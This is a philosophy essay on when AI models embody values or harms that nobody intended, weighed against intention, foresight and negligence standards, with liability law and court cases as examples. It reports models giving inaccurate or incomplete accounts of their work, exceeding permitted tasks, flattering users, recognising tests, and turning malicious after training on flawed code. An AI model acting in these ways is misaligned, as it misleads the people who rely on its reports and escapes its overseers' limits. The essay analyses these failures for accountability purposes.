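OpenAI discovered the full extent of GPT-4o's flattery only after millions of people had the update. In September 2026 it found a more serious problem in another model before release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a release planned for October because the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The press accounts draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report and give no figures for how often the model behaved this way, so it is hard to judge how large the problem was.

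The result was a step backwards from the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement of that model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which models face a difficult or impossible task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had plainly been trying to remove this disposition, so nobody can claim that it wanted the next model to have it.

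OpenAI did want persistence, which is closely related to overstepping. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that it is hard to get a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. Perhaps training rewarded persistence, and overstepping was a side effect. Or perhaps some training tasks were easier to finish by overstepping, so training rewarded that too. Developers could try to tell which happened by checking whether the model oversteps even when it could finish the task with the permissions it has. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and reward correct behaviour.

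If the model was disposed to deceive, it had that disposition before anyone ran the tests. Klenk could say that it already embodied a disvalue, like the loaded gun in the nursery. Because OpenAI kept the model from the public, it never deceived public users, so the disvalue was embodied but not realized in public use. What OpenAI did fits Van de Poel's duty to redesign, but tests of this kind let the duty begin before the harm becomes systematic among users.

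Knowing about the overstepping changes what a release would mean. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, it would have been in the same position as the commissioner who built the low bridge to save money. If OpenAI had kept the overstepping because customers paid more for an agent that ignored its limits, van de Poel could count the disvalue as embodied in the model.

OpenAI soon had to make a similar decision about a milder fault in GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and it released both. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), OpenAI's safety report on the two models, found that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens the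 reassuring results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in deployment.

Nobody seems to have wanted the omissions, but OpenAI knew about them when it released the models. It presumably chose GPT-6.2 for its abilities, and the omissions came with those abilities, like the colour of the small green balls. A manager who relies on one of these models for a progress report may still get an incomplete picture, as she would if OpenAI had never noticed the problem. But she can now read about the tendency beforehand and ask what the report has left out.

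## Whether foreseeability marks the boundary

OpenAI didn't want GPT-6.2 Astra to leave obstacles out of its progress reports, but it knew about the tendency when it released the model. A company that sees a flaw coming and goes ahead can hardly call the result an accident. This suggests a definition based on what makers knew instead of what they wanted:

A model embodies an unintended value V if it is conducive to V and its makers went ahead even though they foresaw this or should have.

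The same holds for disvalues. This proposal is less strict than van de Poel's definition, since nobody has to want the effect, but stricter than Klenk's, under which it doesn't matter what makers know. It implies, plausibly, that the low bridge that a commissioner built to save money embodies exclusion, because he knew that buses wouldn't fit. If the engineer merely copied an old drawing, whether the bridge embodies exclusion depends on whether he should have thought of buses.

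### What makers can foresee

A maker actually foresees an effect if she expects it at the time. An effect is reasonably foreseeable if a competent designer could have predicted it from what people then knew, whether or not this designer did. The proposal has to include effects that makers should have foreseen, because otherwise they could keep their products free of disvalues by not investigating their effects. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that design processes could include steps for assessing a technology's impact, but not all do.

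Expecting an effect is also different from wanting it. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* separates consequences nobody foresaw from harmful ones that people are willing to accept or risk. GPT-6.2's omissions belong with the harms people accept.

A harder problem is that people can foresee a kind of effect without foreseeing the particular one. Suppose a developer can think of 100 bad tendencies that her model might pick up in training. She gives each a 3% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that the model picks up at least one is:

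1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

The designer should be about 95% sure that the model will have some bad tendency but, for each particular tendency, 97% sure that the model won't have it. If the model then turns out to flatter people, it's unclear whether she foresaw this. If her general expectation is enough, nearly every bad tendency of every model is foreseen, because everyone who trains models knows that training brings surprises. But if she must have predicted the exact behaviour, almost nothing is foreseen, since nobody predicts praise for one particular bad poem. A defender of the proposal needs a description between these two, such as "flatters users about their work", and a reason for choosing it.

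### Intending and foreseeing

The distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it is central to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its common modern form, the doctrine permits an act with a good and a bad effect if:

1. The act isn't wrong in itself.
2. The agent aims at the good effect and not the bad one.
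3. The bad effect isn't the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live next door. Another bombs people's homes to terrify the enemy into surrender. The same number of people may die in each raid, but the doctrine can permit only the first, because the second pilot's plan requires the deaths.

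A company that rewards persistence, knowing that its model will sometimes exceed its permissions, is like the first pilot. A company that rewards false praise to keep its subscribers is like the second, because it uses deception as a means. Only the second company's model embodies a disvalue under van de Poel's definition, but both models do under the foresight proposal. The doctrine excuses the first company only if the good effect justifies the harm, but that judgment is about the company's decision to go ahead.

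People can abuse the distinction between intended and foreseen effects by describing their aims very narrowly. In a 1967 example of Philippa Foot's, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They might claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and foresee his death as a side effect. Foot thought this absurd, because the death is too close to what they intend. It is hard to say how close is too close, and philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

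Training raises the same problem. A product team could say that it wanted users to feel proud of their essays, and that the falsehood of the praise was a side effect. But telling the author of a bad essay that it's brilliant is saying something false. The falsehood is part of the praise, whereas the loss of her savings might be a later consequence of bad business advice. So perhaps an effect counts as intended if it is part of what the agent is trying to bring about, but not if it is only a later consequence. This works for the cave, since blowing a man to pieces is a way of killing him. It works less well for Jonathan Bennett's imagined terror bomber, who says he needs people only to seem dead until the war is over. Their deaths aren't part of their seeming dead, yet few people would accept that he didn't intend to kill them.

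The foresight proposal avoids the problem of closeness, because a foreseen effect counts however close it is to the aim. But the proposal includes a great many effects. Car makers know that some of their customers will die in crashes, so every car would embody death. This is a version of van de Poel's worry that artifacts would embody too many values.

### Winner on "unintended" consequences

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner remarks that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom includes anything to prevent them. He grants that nobody could have foreseen some effects. The inventor of magnetic recording, for example, could not have known how widely people would use it. But people could have predicted and limited the rising noise in cities, and they did neither. Van de Poel quotes Winner's remark when he argues that designers must eventually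 redesign a product that keeps causing harm.

The two negatives in the remark don't cancel out. Failing to aim at preventing noise is different from aiming at noise, and an engineer who never thinks about buses has no aim concerning them. Winner goes further, saying that technology always does more than we intend, and that we know this so well that it "has actually become part of our intentions". Innovators hope for pleasant surprises and put up with unpleasant ones as necessary evils. This is a fair description of a company that trains a larger model partly to see what it will be able to do. But expecting surprises in general doesn't show that the company foresaw any particular tendency, let alone intended it.

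Winner's remark doesn't fit GPT-4o's flattery well, because OpenAI's plan included measures to prevent it, among them a written rule against sycophancy. Under the foresight proposal, however, that rule is evidence against OpenAI, because a company that forbids a tendency has evidently thought of it. A company that had never considered sycophancy could deny that it foresaw it, and would only have to argue about whether it should have.

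### The chairman and the environment

The psychology of these judgments also makes intuition harder to rely on. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

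Most people (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally, even though his attitude appears to be the same in both stories. A second experiment described a lieutenant who moves soldiers into or out of enemy fire without caring what happens to them. In that experiment, 77% said the harm was intentional and 30% said the help was. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agent 4.8 points of blame out of 6, but gave the helpful one only 1.4 points of praise.

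Researchers call this asymmetry the Knobe effect, and a review of the research, *The Knobe Effect*, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports the largest test cited here, which presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of those who read about harm, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% of those who read about help. The difference was larger among managers and smaller among first-generation immigrants. Even respondents who said the harm wasn't intentional gave the chairman an average of 3.7 on a blame scale from 1 to 6, so people can blame someone for a side effect without calling it intentional.

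The cause of the effect is much less settled. Knobe thinks that moral judgment helps determine when people apply the concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argue that people call the harm intentional because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. Knobe notes in his reply that they don't dispute that moral considerations affect how people use the word. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo, who think that people's judgments depend on whether someone breaks a norm, moral or otherwise. A chairman breaks a norm by ignoring a warning about harm, but not by ignoring good news.

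*Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* let people choose among several descriptions of what an agent did. They distinguished "intentionally" from "knowingly", and rarely chose "intentionally" for a bad side effect. So the people Knobe surveyed in a park may have wanted to say that the chairman caused the harm knowingly, and chose "intentionally" as the closest available answer.

### Robots, language models and developers

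Some researchers have repeated the experiment with machines. *You Did That on Purpose!* found the asymmetry when the agent in the story was a human or an android, a robot made to look like a person, but not when it was a less lifelike humanoid robot. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), language models were the judges. Base models rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional, but every fine-tuned version rated the bad ones as more intentional. Probably no one fine-tuned the models to do this, so the asymmetry may itself be a disposition no one chose, perhaps picked up from people who share it.

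Neither study is about developers, but *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer, with a story in which an AI system hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer skipped tests that could have predicted the failure. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated foreseeability at an average of 80.8 for the developer who had seen the test results and 61.7 for the one who hadn't tested. But they blamed the two about equally, at 77.8 and 82.2, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

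This seems to support treating a developer who should have foreseen the outcome like one who did, at least for blame. However, the versions differed in what the user wanted. In the version where the developer knew, a criminal asked the system to rob the bank, while the user in the other version asked only for money. The criminal may have drawn some blame away from the developer. Carro and Lagnado also suggest that the developer who knew foresaw attacks on banks in general, not this particular hack.

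### Intuitions about bridges and recommenders

Knobe found an asymmetry opposite to van de Poel's. For van de Poel, a welcome side effect can become an embodied value, while an unwelcome one usually counts as a missing value. The people in Knobe's experiments readily said that the chairman brought about the bad side effect intentionally, but seldom said so of the good one. If the design-intention condition used "intentionally" as they did, a company that knew its recommender would spread falsehoods and didn't care would have built untruth into it, but an equally indifferent company that knew its recommender would leave people better informed wouldn't have built in truth.

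Van de Poel can answer that designing for a value means trying to serve it, which is narrower than the everyday notion. The finding about "knowingly" supports him, since it suggests that ordinary people can draw the same line. The stories also differ importantly from his example, because the chairman says he doesn't care, whereas the designers of the recommender never meant to spread falsehoods and may be sorry that it does.

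Still, the experiments are a reason for caution about intuitions on either side. If blaming the money-saving commissioner leads people to feel that he excluded families intentionally, that feeling isn't independent evidence that he deserves the blame. The outcome can also change people's judgments of what somebody knew. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that participants attributed less knowledge to an AI agent when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused no harm.

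The sense that a recommender embodies untruth could be suspect for the same reason. We can check this against a case where the unplanned effect is good, such as the road embankment that keeps out the sea as well as a dike does. It seems natural to say that the embankment embodies safety, but we would hesitate to say so if we attributed unplanned values to artifacts only when we wanted to condemn somebody. The case against requiring a designer's intention therefore doesn't depend only on harmful examples, though it would be useful to know whether people outside philosophy agree about the embankment.

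### Two models with identical weights

Two companies could fine-tune the same model on the same flawed code in the same way and end up with identical weights. Both want only a coding tool. The first trains its model in 2024, before anyone knows that such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The second trains its model in 2026, after reading about the effect and deciding to take the risk. The foresight proposal implies that only the second model embodies malice. But both models may give the same dangerous answer to a request for medical advice, and no test could tell them apart.

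Klenk's objection from replicas concerned makers who wanted different things, whereas these two companies want the same thing and differ only in what they have read. The result is odder for a single model. If the first company learns of the effect and leaves its model running, the model starts to embody malice because of what the company now knows, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

A defender can reply that some properties depend on history and knowledge. A perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it. A false statement is a lie if the speaker knows it is false and a mistake if she believes it. So it isn't absurd to say that physically identical models embody different values.

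That reply is correct within limits, but the example of the lie supports the opposite conclusion. The speaker's knowledge changes what she does by saying the sentence, but the sentence is equally false in both cases. Similarly, knowing the risk makes the second company's decision to release its model worse than the first company's, but it doesn't make the model any more malicious. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects before doctors discovered the link in 1961. Continuing to sell the tablets was far worse after the discovery, though the tablets were no more dangerous than before.

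If we follow van de Poel in treating an artifact's use plan as part of it, knowledge can change the artifact in one respect. A company that discovers its model's omissions can revise the plan by telling users to ask what a report has left out, and the model will then mislead fewer people. But the makers' knowledge reduces the disvalue in this case, whereas under the foresight proposal their knowledge makes the disvalue embodied.

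Foresight may matter more to what a product expresses. The racist bridge excluded people and also expressed contempt, and a model may express indifference to its users if its makers release it knowing it has a serious flaw. On this view, the 2024 and 2026 models embody the same malice, and the 2026 model also embodies indifference.

### Did anyone predict emergent misalignment?

The example assumes that nobody in 2024 could have foreseen what training on flawed code would do. There is some evidence for this. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that before announcing the result, his team ran a small survey asking people to predict it, without revealing that it had happened. The respondents didn't expect it. Evans also knew of no earlier theory that implied it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up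 by other researchers, describes the people surveyed as experts and says that they found the result highly unexpected.

A small survey by the discoverers isn't strong evidence by itself, since they stood to benefit if the result seemed surprising. But they also found the effect by accident, which is what we would expect if even specialists in this kind of training hadn't predicted it. Researchers had warned for years that models might turn out misaligned in some way, so whether the effect was foreseeable depends on whether such a general warning counts as foreseeing it.

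Developers can now predict more about how a model will misbehave. Li and colleagues measured how far test questions are from the training data, and this distance gives a rough idea of where misbehaviour will be worst. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, so a developer who trains on bad examples has reason to expect the effect to spread.

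A developer may still be unable to say whether her own data will cause emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A careful developer might easily overlook a property like response length.

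Flattery was far easier to foresee, since researchers already knew that raters sometimes reward it. The foresight proposal therefore implies that GPT-4o embodied flattery, while the first model trained on insecure code didn't embody malice. On this account, the more surprising a bad disposition is, the less likely the model is to embody it, and users are least prepared for surprising dispositions.

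## Whether negligence marks the boundary

Under the foresight proposal, every car would embody death, because its makers foresee crashes. One way to exclude the carefully built car is to count a foreseeable harm only if the makers did too little to prevent it. The law of negligence draws roughly this line, and it suggests another definition:

A model embodies an unintended disvalue if it is conducive to that disvalue because its makers failed to take reasonable care.

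This definition covers only disvalues, since makers have no duty to prevent good effects. It therefore can't explain why a road embankment that happens to keep out the sea should embody safety. It could still be right about flattery, malice and deception.

### How much care is enough

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and that the breach harmed her. Foreseeing a risk is not in itself a breach, since reasonable people drive to work even though they foresee a small risk of hitting somebody.

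The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke away from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had secured her badly. A tanker's propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if:

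B < P × L

Hand offered the algebra tentatively. The court held only that the barge should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away.

The case also shows how causation limits negligence. The attendant's absence did not cause the barge to break loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored his protests. But if he had been aboard, he could have called the nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. The owner could therefore recover all the collision damage but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

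Suppose a company can pay $200,000 to test a chatbot for a flaw that could cost its users $30 million:

- If there is a 2% chance of the loss, the expected loss is $600,000, three times the price of the test. Skipping the test is negligent.
- If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $30,000. Skipping the test is not negligent.

The answer changes at a probability of about 0.67%, assuming the test always finds the flaw and fixing it costs nothing. If the test found the flaw only half the time, the threshold would double.

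The chatbot may be the same in both cases, since the probability reflects what a reasonable developer could know before testing. Under this proposal, as under the foresight proposal, identical models can therefore embody different values. And if somebody invents a test that costs $20,000, skipping it becomes negligent even at 0.1%, so the price of a test would help determine what the chatbot embodies.

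A defender could reply that an artifact's values are always relative to a setting, as in Miller's example of a gun among aliens it cannot harm. But that setting matters because it changes what the gun can do to those around it, whereas the price of a test doesn't change what the chatbot does to its users.

### Defects in design

Courts can also judge the product itself. The usual summary of American law on this is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

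This distinction is hard to apply to a trained model because it's unclear what counts as the intended design. If the design is the company's written guidelines, a chatbot that flatters people in violation of them has a manufacturing defect, and the company is liable however careful it was. If the design is the training procedure, the chatbot matches its design, and a claimant has to show that a better alternative existed. Courts would probably prefer the second description, since manufacturing defects normally affect a few items from a production line, while the flattery is in every copy of the model. For GPT-4o, a claimant could offer the earlier version that OpenAI restored as the alternative.

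The test for design defects overlaps with the test for negligence. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the 1998 text, the overwhelming majority of courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, and many recognise that this test originates in negligence. A court that applies it compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, as it would in a negligence case.

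The consumer expectations test depends more directly on what the product does. According to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a product passes if it performs as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended and reasonably foreseeable use. A user who asks for blunt criticism doesn't expect false praise, so the flattering chatbot would probably fail. But the Restatement doesn't accept this test as an independent criterion, and one reason to be wary of it is that the chatbot would pass once everybody had learned to expect flattery.

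### The European directive

European law separates the product from its maker's conduct more clearly. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't at fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and the preamble, as printed in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), makes clear that this includes AI systems used over a network. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier ones.

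Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is responsible for harm the product causes. A care robot that learned from hurried nurses to skip safety checks would be an example. A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't learn in this way after release, but the manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

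A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence seems narrower than the one the foresight proposal would allow for the first model trained on insecure code. Specialists didn't predict that model's malice, but Betley's group discovered it by asking the model ordinary questions, which shows that a defect can be easy to find even when it is impossible to predict.

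Even when the defence succeeds, the product is still defective under the directive, and the manufacturer is only exempt from paying. This is close to the distinction between embodiment and blame. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". By that standard, disclosing a model's tendency to omit obstacles from its reports would not by itself excuse the omissions if they caused damage that the directive covers.

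The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, with some exceptions for professional use. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not create liability by themselves. The user who invests her savings in a bad business plan would therefore get no compensation, even if she thinks the chatbot's praise was unsafe. The directive is a good model for judging products without judging motives, but its list of harms leaves out many disvalues.

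Claimants also need evidence about systems they can't inspect. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The rule suits cases where a flaw shows up in a chatbot's behaviour but nobody can locate it in the weights.

### Disparate impact

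Under American employment law, a job requirement can be unlawful because of its effects, a rule that goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, used a high-school diploma requirement and general aptitude tests to decide who could get its better jobs. These excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they measured the ability to do the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minorities and are unrelated to the job.

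Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Congress has since written it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026), the claimant first identifies a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Applicants rejected by a hiring model wouldn't have to show that anybody wanted to exclude them or that the developer was careless. Winner's example of steps that shut out wheelchair users through long neglect has the same structure.

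Federal agencies have turned against the rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*. The department believes unequal effects should serve as evidence to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

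Neither the president nor the department can repeal Title VII. The National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and that private claimants and state agencies can still bring these cases. It also reports that Kalpana Kotagal, an EEOC commissioner, objected to the retreat because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases".

The dispute is partly about the question that divides van de Poel from Klenk. The department thinks exclusion matters legally as a sign of intent, while in *Griggs* it mattered even without intent. The department also worries that employers will make decisions based on race to avoid liability. That may be a reason for a narrower law, but it doesn't show that a hiring model excludes fewer people when nobody intended the exclusion.

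### What courts have decided about feeds and chatbots

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube and in failing to warn users of the dangers. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, jurors had to ignore the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They instead considered features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Her lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her depression and anxiety, not that it was the only cause.

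The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta responsible for paying 70%. Both companies promised to appeal, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, so the jury did not rule on them. In a separate case in New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators.

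The Los Angeles verdict isn't a clear example of a disvalue that nobody chose. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and KIOS reports that the jury concluded they had deliberately built their apps to be addictive. If that is right, van de Poel's definition also covers the case, since the designers aimed at compulsive use, even if they didn't aim at depression.

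In chatbot cases, courts have mostly decided whether the claims can proceed. In *Garcia*, a federal judge in Florida in May 2025 allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product, while The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that the court treated it as one because the claims concerned specific design features. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits.

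In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame its "sycophantic design", among other things. A related federal lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In April the judge decided only that it could run alongside a similar case in a state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI in October. That month OpenAI also asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

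None of these cases has yet produced a decision on whether a chatbot's flattery is a defect or a result of negligence. Such a decision might not settle much philosophically, because legal results often depend on matters unrelated to a product's values. In December 2025, for example, a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction to DraftKings, a gambling service, because it held that state law requires a physical injury. A court applying another state's law could find the same app defective.

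### Careful makers and careless makers

A careful company might test a medical chatbot before release for every harmful tendency known to specialists, and still miss that it tells patients to stop taking their pills whenever they write in rhyme. Nobody had reason to test for this, so the company wasn't negligent, and by the negligence proposal the chatbot embodies no disregard for safety. But a patient who writes in rhyme has the same reason to object to the chatbot as if the company had been reckless.

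A careless company might skip every test and happen to release a chatbot that gives excellent advice. The company has behaved badly and may do so again, but nothing is wrong with this chatbot. The proposal gets this case right, but only because it requires the model to be conducive to a disvalue in addition to requiring negligence.

Or the careless company's chatbot might be harmful in a way that the skipped tests wouldn't have revealed. Then the company's carelessness didn't cause the harm, just as the attendant's absence didn't cause the *Anna C* to break loose, and the proposal implies that the chatbot embodies no disvalue. It also implies that the worse the available tests are, the fewer disvalues models embody. Anyone could then claim that models were becoming safer by not developing better tests, at least until that failure itself counted as negligent.

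### Negligence as a lack of regard

The best defence of the proposal is that negligence shows what the makers ranked lower. Some philosophers think that careless people are at fault because they give too little weight to other people's interests. Hand's formula can make this precise. Let *w* be the value that a company puts on a dollar of its users' losses, compared with a dollar of its own. A company that knows the figures, and acts on this value, pays for the test if:

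w × P × L > B

If it skips the $200,000 test when the expected loss is $600,000, then *w* is at most one third, meaning it values a dollar of its users' money at no more than about 33 cents of its own. If the expected loss is $30,000, *w* could be as high as 6.7, so it could skip the test and still care a great deal about its users.

This calculation applies only to a company that considered the risk, and many negligent people never do. The philosopher Angela Smith addresses such cases in her 2005 paper *Responsibility for Attitudes*, which begins with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She didn't choose to forget, but she thinks that what we notice and remember tends to reflect what we judge important, so the friend has some reason to feel slighted. Similarly, a company that checks its payment system every hour but never checks whether its chatbot misleads lonely people has shown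 something about its priorities, even if nobody there compared the two.

Not all negligence is like this. In his 2009 book *Who Knew?*, George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she deals with a problem at her children's school. She is fond of the dog and simply forgets about it. A court would compare her with a reasonable person and might well find her negligent, though she doesn't rank the dog's life below anything else. Large companies make such mistakes too, as when two teams each believe the other has run a test.

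When negligence does reflect how a company ranks its aims, the product can end up with the same ranking. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot with one point for keeping a user talking and a tenth of a point for accuracy. Training will tend to produce a chatbot that prefers an engaging falsehood to a dull truth, so its ranking of replies matches the company's ranking of aims. This seems to me the most promising link between negligence and embodiment. The Los Angeles jury saw evidence that points in this direction. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes an internal Meta document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." This shows that Meta wanted young users, but to show that it ranked their health lower, we would also need to know what it did when the two conflicted.

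But the chatbot's ranking can differ from the company's. A company that cares deeply about accuracy might set the same rewards because its engineers made an excusable mistake about how to measure it, and its chatbot would prefer the same falsehoods. If a company sets its rewards well but negligently skips the final test, the omission doesn't change the chatbot's weights, although the test might have stopped the release. The company's low ranking of users' interests then explains why the chatbot reached them, but not how it ranks its replies.

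If the ranking is in the chatbot, testers can find it by checking how the chatbot replies when engagement and accuracy conflict, without knowing whether anyone was negligent. Knowing about the negligence can still help them decide where to look. An investigator who learns that a company rewarded engagement ten times as much as accuracy has good reason to suspect flattery, but she still has to test the chatbot.
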